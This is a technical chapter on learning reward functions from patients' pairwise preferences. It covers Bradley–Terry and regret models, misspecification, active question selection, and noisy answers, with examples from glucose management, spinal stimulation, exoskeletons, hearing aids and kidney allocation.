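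Neural networks can learn from raw recordings, such as a full glucose trace, without designers choosing the features. Some can also give a reward that depends on earlier events, so that a third episode of low glucose in one night counts for more than the first. Kaufmann and colleagues list datasets ranging from tens of labels to millions. A single patient will rarely answer more than a few dozen questions, which is too few to train a network from scratch. A project could pool answers from many patients or start from a network trained on related data, but the reward learned for one patient would then depend partly on other people's preferences.

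For a treatment policy, it makes sense to start with a linear model and test whether a more flexible one predicts unseen answers better. If it does, the designers can look for the feature the linear model lacks and add it. Decision trees are another option, and researchers have used them to make learned rewards easier to read.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Pairwise comparisons cannot determine some properties of the reward, no matter how many there are. One is its zero point, because a constant added to every step cancels out when the two options are equally long. This is harmless if every trajectory lasts 24 hours, but it can reverse the goal if trajectories vary in length, as hospital stays do. Suppose each day in intensive care has a reward of −1, so that two equally successful stays of four and ten days score −4 and −10. Adding 2 to each day's reward changes the scores to 4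 and 10, and the longer stay then scores higher. Comparisons of one-day clips cannot determine which version is right.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022) report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often make every run of a task the same length. Comparing fragments of different lengths would help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022) proved that unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length, including empty ones, determine the reward of every possible step if people's errors are exactly logistic.

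Comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine when the reward was earned. A model could assign the reward for a good insulin dose at injection or three hours later, when glucose is back in range, and the day's total would be the same. The same policy is best either way in the setting where the answers were collected.

The scale of the reward is also unknown if the respondent's consistency is unknown. With a reliability parameter β, the probability of choosing A becomes σ(β(R(A) − R(B))). Weights of 0.4 and −1.0 with β = 1 predict the same answers as weights of 0.2 and −0.5 with β = 2. We therefore cannot distinguish a careless patient with strong preferences from a careful patient with weak ones unless we already know the true reward difference for some comparisons. The scale doesn't affect a policy that only maximises this reward, but it matters when training also penalises departures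 from recorded care.

Even perfectly consistent answers may not show whether a risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives either a win or −10, with equal chances. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a respondent who never makes mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Similarly, a patient who always ranks a cure above their present condition, and their present condition above paralysis, has not revealed whether they would accept an operation that could cure or paralyse them.

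Bradley–Terry fitting infers the strength of a preference from how often people contradict themselves. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. A safer method is to ask the patient to choose between the operation, with its risks stated as odds, and no operation.

Comparisons also provide no information about behaviour that never appears in them. If no day shown to the patient included a seizure, the feature difference for seizures is always zero, and so is the gradient for that weight. The weight therefore stays at its initial value, which is often near zero. A Gaussian process would at least indicate uncertainty about seizures, but a neural network assigns them a reward without doing so. The same problem arises when a project uses the learned reward in a hospital or patient group whose typical situations are very different. Skalse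 and colleagues note that the learned reward there depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

### When people judge decisions and not totals

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, more data brings the fit closer to the truth. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work proving this. More data can help even when random errors are frequent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons in which Bradley–Terry noise had reversed about a third of the answers, and the trend found with noise-free answers persisted. These guarantees no longer hold when the assumed model of choice is wrong, which statisticians call *misspecification*.

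Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the regret of each clip instead of its total reward. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from situation s onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in s_end is

regret(A) = V*(s₀) − [R(A) + V*(s_end)],

and the probability of choosing A is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). Unlike the total, regret takes into account the situation in which the clip leaves the patient.

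The difference can reverse the learned reward. For example, over a three-hour period, each hour with glucose in range might truly be worth 1 and each hour of low glucose −1. Clip A shows only the first hour, with glucose in range, but the patient has just taken far too much insulin and the next two hours will be low whatever anyone does. Clip B shows an hour that began low, but the patient ate sugar during it and the next two hours will be in range.

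| | Total in the clip | Best total afterwards | Best total from the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (overdose) | 1 | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Clip B (recovery) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A patient who judges by regret picks B with probability σ(4), or 98%. The usual model uses only the total reward in each clip, so fitting it to those answers makes an hour of low glucose worth 4 points more than an hour in range, when it is actually worth 2 points less. The patient answered sensibly, and collecting more answers to this question would only make the wrong reward more certain.

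Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 answers from 50 online participants, who compared short clips of a delivery game after learning its rules. A model that always predicted 50% had a loss of 0.69 per answer. The total-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual answers typical probabilities of 54% and 57%. The regret model predicted better, but both models left most of the variation in answers unexplained.

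The models also led to different policies when data were scarce. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the total-reward model, and with 181 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model performed worse than choosing actions at random.

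Regret has drawbacks in medicine. Calculating it requires the best policy for every reward that the fitting process considers, which takes a lot of computation in a game and is very hard to establish from hospital records. Using regret also assumes that respondents recognise a good decision, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge will be less true where people have less expertise. For example, someone newly diagnosed with diabetes may see only a normal reading in clip A and miss the overdose that a patient with long experience of the disease may spot.

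Using clips long enough to show the consequences of the decisions in them can reduce the problem. The two models agree exactly when both clips start in the same situation, run until nothing more can happen, and have predictable results. If the clips above had covered all three hours, their totals would have been −1 and 1, and the usual model would also have favoured the recovery.

### When errors do not follow the logistic curve

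Even people who do compare totals may not make errors in the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticise the assumption that human choices follow a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics that includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. They argue that feedback depends on the person and the context and changes over time, for example as people tire or learn more about the system. Theirs is a position paper and presents no new data.

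Suppose a patient chooses a mild improvement over their present condition 60% of the time, and their present condition over a lasting injury 90% of the time. Suppose also that their probability of choosing the better option rises linearly, as ½(1 + difference in reward), until it reaches 100%. If the present condition has a reward of 0, the improvement is worth 0.2 and the injury −0.8. The patient should then accept an operation that leads to the improvement if it succeeds and the injury if it fails, provided its chance of success is above 80%. A logistic model fitted to the same answers gives rewards of 0.41 and −2.20, which raise the threshold to 84%. A policy trained on those rewards would refuse an operation with an 82% chance of success, although accepting it would be better by the patient's own values.

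The fitted rewards in this example have the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the right order is enough for picking the best response. That is true when the outcome of each option is certain, but treatment outcomes rarely are. In simulated control tasks, *Sign-SZPO* (2025) generated artificial respondents' choices from a linear curve, while most of the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of these performed significantly worse as a result. The paper's own method, which relies on which option wins more often and doesn't assume a particular curve, maintained its performance.

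Some patterns of choice, such as cycles, are inconsistent with any set of reward scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four options, a to d, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94%, and c beats b 64%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem that, if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against all the others. Here b and d have almost identical averages (61.5% and 61.3%), so the fitted model gives b only about an even chance of beating d, although respondents almost always choose b. Removing c would put b far ahead of d, so the result also depends on which other options the designers included.

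### How far the errors can spread

Most theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which the data are recorded actions instead of comparisons. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. However, the proof assumes that the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which real people are unlikely to do.

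Their encouraging result holds when the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward weights change in any direction. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average gap between real and assumed behaviour, measured by *KL divergence*. With c = 0.5 and a gap of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. In experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a lunar-landing game, small gaps likewise did not cause large errors.

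This guarantee does not carry over directly to comparisons. The glucose question depends only on 3 × (hour weight) + 2 × (episode weight), so raising the hour weight by 2 and lowering the episode weight by 3 leaves the probability unchanged. There is no curvature in that direction, so c is zero. Only a varied set of questions can supply it. The guarantee also limits only the error in the weights, not the harm done by the resulting policy. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, small errors in the reward can lead to large differences in performance.

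Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. Their conclusion is the safer assumption for a treatment policy, since nobody can verify in advance that patients meet the condition in the encouraging theorem.

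Simulations suggest that ignoring people's biases harms a reward model more than the biases themselves do. In *Human irrationality* (2021), when the learner knew which bias a simulated person had, the type of bias affected the learned reward far less than wrongly assuming the standard noisy-but-rational model did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and settled for a small reward nearby. Under the standard model, this choice implied that the larger, more distant reward was hardly any better. Similarly, if a patient gives little thought to kidney damage ten years away, a reward model fitted to their choices could treat the damage as unimportant.

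One advantage of pairwise comparisons is that the learner knows which options the person had, because they are on the screen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a learner that is wrong about this can, in the extreme case, update towards the opposite of the true reward. This mistake is easy to make with hospital records, which seldom list the treatments that a patient couldn't afford or was never offered.

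A team can look for misspecification by fitting several choice models to the same answers and comparing the trade-offs they imply. Suppose avoiding an episode of low glucose is worth 1.4 hours in range under the total-reward model and five hours under the regret model. If both models predict new answers about equally well, the data are not enough to determine how much risk of low glucose the patient would accept, and the team should ask the patient about that risk directly before training a policy on either figure.

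## Choosing the next question, with examples from patients and device users

A patient can answer perhaps a few dozen questions comparing written descriptions before tiring. Comparing two settings of a device takes longer, because the patient has to walk, stand or listen with each one. Each answer provides at most one bit of information. *Active learning* is meant to get more from each answer by using the earlier ones to choose the next question.

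### How an active learner chooses

An active learner repeats four steps:

1. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each candidate reward.
2. It scores every available question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward.
3. It asks the question with the highest score.
4. It updates the belief from the answer, using the Bayesian calculation described earlier, and returns to step 2.

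The usual score is the *expected information gain*, which Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write in a form that is easy to compute:

information = H(average of P) − average of H(P).

Here P is the chance that the patient picks the first option under one candidate reward, and the averages are taken over the learner's belief about the reward. The function H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. H(average of P) is high when the answer is hard to predict. Subtracting the average of H(P) removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, which arises when the patient finds the options close.

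The earlier glucose example had two candidate reward models that were equally likely at first. The cautious one gave 0.40 per hour in range and −1.00 per low episode, and the less cautious one gave 0.61 and −0.86. The table shows scores for three questions that could distinguish the two models.

| How the first day differs from the second | Chance of choosing it, cautious weights | Chance of choosing it, less cautious weights | Expected information |
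|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more hours in range, 2 more lows | 31% | 52% | 0.03 bits |
| 8 more hours in range, 4 more lows | 31% | 81% | 0.19 bits |
| 3 more hours in range, 2 fewer lows | 96% | 97% | Under 0.001 bits |

The patient in that example answered the question in the top row, which was a poor one. The middle question is worth nearly six times as much. If the patient picks the day with more lows, the probability of the less cautious weights rises from 50% to 72%; otherwise it falls to 22%. The bottom question is useful for checking that the patient understood the task, but it reveals almost nothing about the trade-off.

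A neural network can represent too many reward functions to list, so the learner samples some from its current probability distribution over them and averages over the sample.

### Looking only for the best setting

Someone fitting a device to one patient may need only the setting that suits the patient best, not the whole reward function. Researchers call the problem of finding that setting through pairwise comparisons *duelling bandits*. The algorithm repeatedly picks two settings for the patient to compare and uses the answers to avoid testing poor settings too often.

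In the standard version, each duel has a regret, which is the sum of two numbers, one for each setting tried. Each number is the chance that the best setting would beat that setting, minus one half. If the best setting would beat one of them 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the regret is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Comparing the best setting with itself gives zero regret. This measure suits medicine because the patient has to experience every setting the learner tries.

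*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* tackles the same problem with a model of how reward varies across settings, usually a Gaussian process. Two rules for choosing the next setting are common. *Thompson sampling* draws one reward function from the posterior and tries the setting that scores highest under it. An *upper confidence bound* adds a bonus for uncertainty to each setting's estimated reward, and the learner tries the setting with the highest total. Suppose setting A has an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while B has an estimate of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.4. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8, so the learner explores by trying B. If the bonus is a fifth of the uncertainty, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.48, so the learner tries A.

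A learner of this kind has uncertain estimates for the settings it has stopped testing. That is acceptable for a device that will run at one setting, but risky for a reward model that will train a policy, because training searches the whole model for high scores, including regions where the patient answered few questions.

### Spinal stimulation for standing

Some people with paralysed legs can stand while electrodes implanted over the lower spinal cord stimulate it. The best stimulation pattern differs greatly between patients, and clinicians search for it largely by trial and error. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (Sui, Yue and Burdick, 2017) used duelling bandits to guide the search in two patients.

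The device allowed about 43 million configurations, which clinical knowledge narrowed to between 1,000 and 10,000. The study included 414 comparisons in total, and each trial of a configuration lasted about five minutes. Even with only 1,000 configurations, 414 comparisons were too few to try each one once in both patients.

The algorithm handled this by counting each result toward similar patterns too. It measured similarity by the correlation between the electric fields that two patterns produce. When one pattern beat another, patterns similar to the winner received part of a win and patterns similar to the loser received part of a loss. The algorithm dropped a pattern once its estimated win rate was clearly below the leader's. The margin of error in that test shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. Sharing results between similar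 patterns therefore made the search feasible.

Clinicians, not the patients, supplied the preferences. They watched the patients stand and judged which attempt was better, partly because neither motion capture nor recordings of muscle activity measured standing satisfactorily. In the terms used earlier, this was a question of fact for professionals. Sui and colleagues note that different attempts can look alike to a non-specialist.

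Neither patient could voluntarily control their leg muscles, but the researchers report that patients could bear their full weight while standing under the stimulation the algorithm found. For one patient, the published list of the algorithm's best patterns included all those that physicians had picked by hand, plus others that performed well. The researchers concluded that the algorithm did no worse than specialists. However, nobody knows the true best pattern, and two patients are too few to show that the method would save time or improve standing in general.

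### Exoskeletons

Walking exoskeletons are motorised frames that move or assist the legs. Users can judge their own comfort, and researchers have no established measurement that could replace that judgement. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested an algorithm called COSPAR on Atalante, an exoskeleton designed for people who cannot walk unaided. After each short walk, the user said whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Users had trouble remembering more than two walks at once, so they compared only the latest two. They could also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step, and COSPAR recorded the suggested gait as preferred to the one they had just tried.

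COSPAR recalculates its estimates for every possible gait after each answer, which becomes impractical as the number of adjustable features grows. Ten values for each of six features would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LINECOSPAR. In each round, LINECOSPAR draws a line in a random direction through the best gait found so far and limits the calculation to gaits on that line and gaits the user has already given answers about.

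Two later studies used lighter devices that assist the hips. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, fitted a linear reward to the whole range of settings instead of looking only for the best one. Participants walked for 20 seconds with each of two patterns of assistance, with five seconds unassisted in between, and then chose the one they preferred. Twelve comparisons take nine minutes of walking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used an upper confidence bound with a large bonus for one option in each pair and a smaller bonus for the other. Both bonuses shrank as answers accumulated, and the algorithm drew most of its candidates from near settings the user had liked.

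| Study | Participants | Features adjusted | Questions | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSPAR, Tucker and colleagues | 3 | Step length | 20 walks each | All three people's blind rankings of three gaits matched the model |
| LINECOSPAR, Tucker and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 30 walks each | The learned gait beat random gaits in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 comparisons each | Most people preferred the learned pattern to altered versions, but four did not when only the rise times changed |
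| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons per run | The learned pattern beat random patterns 90.7% of the time |

The individual results behind the LINECOSPAR total varied. Four participants preferred the learned gait in all four of their checks, one preferred it in three, and one in a single check. Someone answering at random would choose the learned gait in all four checks one time in 16, so each participant's results are weak evidence either way. COSPAR was also tested with two features at a time, but on only one person.

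Beating a random setting is an easy test that doesn't show the learned setting is the best one, or better than the one a technician would have chosen. In the August 2026 study, people picked the learned pattern less often when the random one was similar to it. Ramella and colleagues set a harder test by altering the learned pattern itself, and four people's results failed this test. They suggest that users care less about how quickly the assistance builds up once its peak comes at the right time. Twelve answers may also have been too few to learn all six weights.

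Participants in the LINECOSPAR study preferred different gaits from the same machine. A measure that scores gaits higher for dynamic balance, in which the body moves ahead of its support as in ordinary walking, correctly predicted all of one participant's choices but only 12.5% of another's. The opposite measure predicted all of the second participant's choices, so a single default gait would have suited one of them badly.

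All 22 participants in these four studies were able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. These users may also be less able to feel a badly fitting device or recover from a stumble, so these results are weak evidence of how well the questions would work for them.

### Keeping the search safe

An active learner has a reason to try unfamiliar settings because it is uncertain about them. The simplest protection is to remove dangerous settings before the search begins. Ramella and colleagues limited peak assistance to between 5 and 8 newton-metres, although the motors could produce 32, because varying stronger assistance might cause discomfort or make people march. Liu and colleagues forced every proposed setting into a safe range they had fixed in advance. The Atalante trials used only gaits that engineers had computed beforehand.

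The best setting may lie outside the bounds. All eight of Ramella and colleagues' participants ended with the peak of hip-extension assistance near the earliest time allowed, so an earlier peak might have suited them better. The linear reward may also have contributed to this result, since it is always highest at one end of a range. A clinician can decide whether to widen the bounds, but the algorithm should not do so on its own.

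Keeping each change in settings small also protects patients. COSPAR let users suggest changes of 10% or 20% of the range of step lengths, but the algorithm's own proposals could jump across the range. A project with frail patients could require each new setting to be close to one the patient has already tolerated. The search would then take longer and might end at a setting that is decent but not the best, which is usually acceptable.

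Someone must also be able to stop a trial. Exoskeleton users started and ended each walk themselves, and two trainers stood beside the patients in the spinal-stimulation study. When a patient or clinician ends a trial early, the learner should record the setting as unacceptable and not try it again. If the learner treated the trial as a missing answer, the setting would remain available, and uncertainty about it could lead the learner to propose it again.

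Some questions should never involve a trial. The most informative glucose question in the table concerned a day with four extra episodes of low glucose. A patient can judge a written description of that day, but no study should cause those episodes to get an answer. The information score does not measure harm, so designers have to exclude such trials from the list of available questions.

Fatigue is also a safety problem, because tired people are more likely to stumble. Liu and colleagues gave participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's session under two hours.

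### Hearing aids: a long research record and no standard clinical method

Hearing researchers have used paired comparisons for nearly half a century. Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, attribute the method's popularity to its simplicity and to how little the listener has to remember. A listener can hear two settings within seconds and needs no vocabulary for describing sound.

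Clinics usually start fitting a hearing aid with a formula based on data from many people with hearing loss. A professional measures the quietest sounds the person can hear at each pitch, and the formula uses these measurements to set the amplification. The professional then adjusts the amplification to the person's needs, but there is still no widely accepted or standard method for doing this. Nearly half of hearing-aid users are dissatisfied with their fitting.

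An experiment described by Tasnim and colleagues suggests why comparisons have not replaced other methods. Twenty people with hearing loss compared a manufacturer's setting with one that amplified less around 1 kHz. They liked the two equally overall, but preferred the manufacturer's setting for understanding speech and for soft speech, and the alternative for comfort and in cafeteria noise. A clinic that asked only "Which do you prefer?" would get an answer that depended on the sound it played. If it asked 20 questions for each of 12 listening situations, it would need 240 answers.

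Researchers have tried several ways of reducing that number. One group used earlier participants' answers, from a collection of 576 comparisons, to form an initial estimate of each new listener's preferences. Its model predicted new preferences better than the two other models the group tested. Another group divided a space of 24 adjustable features into a limited number of presets and used duelling bandits to find the best preset for each person. A smartphone app called SoundSense Learn lets users compare settings in the places where they have trouble hearing. The clinic therefore doesn't have to imitate those places, but no professional is present during the comparisons.

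### Whether an immediate preference is the right target

All these methods assume that people can recognise a good setting soon after trying it, but this may not hold for a device that takes practice. The LINECOSPAR participants had never used an exoskeleton before, and each tested gaits for only about an hour. Tucker and colleagues note that preferences may change over time, and they leave building a learner that allows for this to later work. A learner that relies on first impressions could reject a setting before the user has got used to it.

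This is a particular danger for methods that drop losing settings early. One remedy is to choose two or three promising settings through quick comparisons, let the patient use each for a while, and then ask again. The later answer deserves more weight when the patient will use the device for years, but it can still be wrong because people can get used to a setting that serves them poorly. A project therefore needs to measure how much the device helps patients as well as how much they like it.

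Several trials that Tasnim and colleagues review did both. In two of them, each with ten people with hearing loss, participants significantly preferred their personalised settings to the standard ones, and tests of word recognition in noise found no harm. In a third, 20 people used the SoundSense Learn method to adjust their hearing aids in 12 sound scenes. They rated audio quality significantly higher, but comfort varied between scenes and their ratings of speech clarity did not improve significantly. People in these trials got sound they liked better, but none of the trials showed that they understood speech better. With only ten people each, the first two could also have missed a small loss of understanding.

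Exoskeleton results are more favourable, but they depend on the comparison. Liu and colleagues measured energy use in only two or three people per test. Walking on a treadmill with the learned assistance took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than walking with the device switched off, which left the user carrying 3.8 kg of dead weight. Compared with wearing no device, which is a potential user's actual alternative, the saving was 8.6% to 13.0%. On an 800-metre outdoor route it was 4.5%. In two people, peak muscle activity was also about a fifth higher with random patterns of assistance than with the learned ones. This is modest evidence that the patterns users preferred also benefited them.

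A physical measurement can also be the wrong check if it doesn't reflect what the device is for. Energy use did not indicate users' preferences in the COSPAR trial, because Atalante does the walking without effort from the user. A hearing aid is meant to help its user understand speech, so an audiologist could let the user choose freely among settings that keep word recognition above an agreed level.

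### When random questions do as well

Choosing questions actively does not always help. Zhou and Biyik compared it with random questioning in 12 simulated tasks, including robot movement and maze navigation. Each task used 60 questions, and the simulated answers contained some errors. They tried five ways of representing uncertainty about a neural-network reward. Choosing questions by expected information significantly improved learning for three of them, but not for their own method, which was among the most accurate with either kind of question.

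The rule for scoring questions also matters. One simpler rule is to pick the question on which the candidate rewards disagree most. With this rule, the method did much worse than picking questions at random in two tasks, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a large maze.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with comparisons collected from many people online. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. This is probably because the annotators wanted different things. Zhou and Biyik's method was designed for a single respondent and uses one bell curve to represent what that person might prefer. If half the respondents would accept more lows for more hours in range and half would not, the curve centers on a compromise that describes neither group. The method then chooses questions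 that refine this compromise instead of questions that would show which group each respondent belongs to.

For a device fitted to one person, active questioning is still sensible, as long as the designers have tested the scoring rule. A project that pools answers from many patients should keep a separate belief for each patient or group, or ask at random. Some random questions are useful in either case, because they let the team check whether the active ones are helping, and they cover parts of the reward that a mistaken belief would lead the learner to ignore.

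## Measuring and correcting inconsistent answers

People sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question again. A reward model can tolerate a fair amount of this inconsistency, depending on how often it happens and which questions it affects.

### Asking the same question again

A team can measure how often answers change by repeating some questions later in the session or on another day, with the two options swapped between left and right. Without the swap, a patient who always presses the left-hand button would look perfectly consistent. Attention checks show how many answers come from people who aren't reading, and give a rough lower limit for the flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded answer is the reverse of the respondent's settled judgement. If 3% of answers to these checks favour a treatment that is worse in every way, ε is probably at least 3%, and higher on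 questions that take more thought.

Researchers report inconsistency on repeated questions as either a *deviation rate*, which is how often people depart from their own usual answer, or a *disagreement rate*, which is how often two answers from the same person differ. Suppose a patient departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers to the same question differ when exactly one is a departure, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A team that mistook this 32% for the deviation rate would correct for far more error than there is.

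Repeating a question only a few times makes people look more consistent than they are. If someone answers a question six times by tossing a coin, their more common answer makes up 66% of their answers on average, so they seem to deviate only 34% of the time. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Repeating easy questions helps distinguish a careless respondent from one who finds the options nearly equal, because a careful person should answer easy questions the same way every time.

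### A study of kidney allocation

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
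- expected working hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the organ

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons between patients. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled each time. In two of them, nearly every feature favoured the same patient. In the other four, the features that differed were evenly split. In one of those four, the first patient is obese and has no children, while the second is of normal weight and has three. But the second also had one drink a day and has two convictions for violent crimes, while the first has neither. The patients are otherwise identical. The longer version of the paper lists all six comparisons.

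Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. Sessions took 22 minutes on average and were about 45 hours apart. These 404 people were fewer than a third of the original participants and had proved attentive and persistent, so the public as a whole may be less consistent.

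On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent on the two easy comparisons. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers, with fewer than 50 people each, found similar rates of about 10–18% on controversial comparisons.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's other answers and used it to estimate how close the two patients seemed to that person. Consistency fell by about four percentage points for each one-point decrease in the gap between the patients' scores. People who relied on more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent. The researchers conclude that the changes in people's answers are not just random noise. The link with the number of features is reasonable support for this conclusion, but the link with closeness is weaker evidence, because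 random errors are also more common between close options under the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers then looked for changes in how people weighed the features by fitting a separate model to each session. They measured how much more often than chance two sessions' models made the same choice on new comparisons. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Sixty answers give imprecise estimates of eight weights, so two models would differ somewhat even if a person's values stayed the same.

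Predictions tended to be worse for people whose answers changed more. The researchers split participants at the median on the stability of both their answers and their fitted models. The largest groups were the 147 people stable on both measures and the 153 unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the stable one. When a single language model, GPT-2, was trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was only five points, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

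Part of the 16-point difference would occur even with a perfect model. If someone departs from their usual answer on a fifth of new questions, a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time. A better sign of changing values is that predictions for the unstable group became worse as more time passed after training. The decline was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, and constant noise would not produce it. However, the researchers put people in this group partly because their models changed between sessions, so some of the decline results from the grouping.

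### Noise or a change of mind

When answers change, developers have to decide which ones to train on. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of moral view and ignore a change caused by tiredness or inattention. But the two can look the same in the data. For example, many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were saving effort, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them.

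Asking each repeated question twice per session can help distinguish random error from a change in the patient. Suppose a patient chooses A both times on Monday and B both times on Thursday. If the patient had one settled answer but randomly gave the other 20% of the time, this pattern would appear only about 3% of the time, while the two answers within a session would differ on at least one of the days 54% of the time. A clean switch between sessions therefore suggests that something about the patient changed, though it could be their mood or pain that day rather than their values.

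How to correct inconsistent answers depends on their cause. If a patient has lived with a side effect for a month and now minds it less, the later answers deserve more weight. If the patient was drowsy during the second session, the team should treat those answers as errors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify the cause for an individual from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too. The team could show the patient both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why.

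The study asked members of the public to make hypothetical decisions and followed them for about two weeks at most. Patients' views may change more over months of illness, and transplant professionals may answer differently.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Suppose a respondent's settled judgement favours A with probability P, and each recorded answer has the same probability ε of being reversed. The records show A either when the respondent favours A and no flip occurs, or when they favour B and a flip does occur. The recorded chance of A is therefore

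(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

With a flip rate of 20%, a true 90% chance of preferring A to B is recorded as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so the fitted difference falls by roughly half, from 2.20 to 1.05. A still ranks ahead of B, because the recorded chance minus ½ equals (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), where P is the true chance and ε is the flip rate. This has the same sign as P − ½ whenever ε is below ½.

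Random flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, which matters when a treatment has uncertain results:

| True chance of choosing A | Recorded chance with 20% flips | True difference in reward | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The operation described earlier leads to either a mild improvement or a lasting injury. If the patient chooses the improvement over their present condition 60% of the time, and their present condition over the injury 99% of the time, the true rewards make the operation worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92%. The fitted rewards lower this threshold to 85%. A policy trained on this model would therefore accept almost twice the risk of injury that the patient would, even though the model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

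Random flips also increase the number of answers a project needs. For closely matched options, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate ε of 20% and 25 at 40%, and at 50% the answers contain no information.

### Errors that depend on the question

Flip rates usually differ between questions. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses the same formula but lets the flip rate ε depend on the pair of options. A respondent may be reliable on most pairs but unreliable when the options look alike or an important detail is hidden.

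If ε, the probability that an answer is reversed, exceeds one half for some pairs, the recorded order of those pairs reverses. For example, a glucose chart might show a brief but dangerous low at night as a small dip that patients easily overlook. Suppose 70% of respondents would prefer the day without the low if they understood the chart, but the misleading chart reverses 60% of the answers. The day without the low then wins only 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns to give the day with the low a higher reward. When most respondents make the same mistake, collecting more answers will not correct it.

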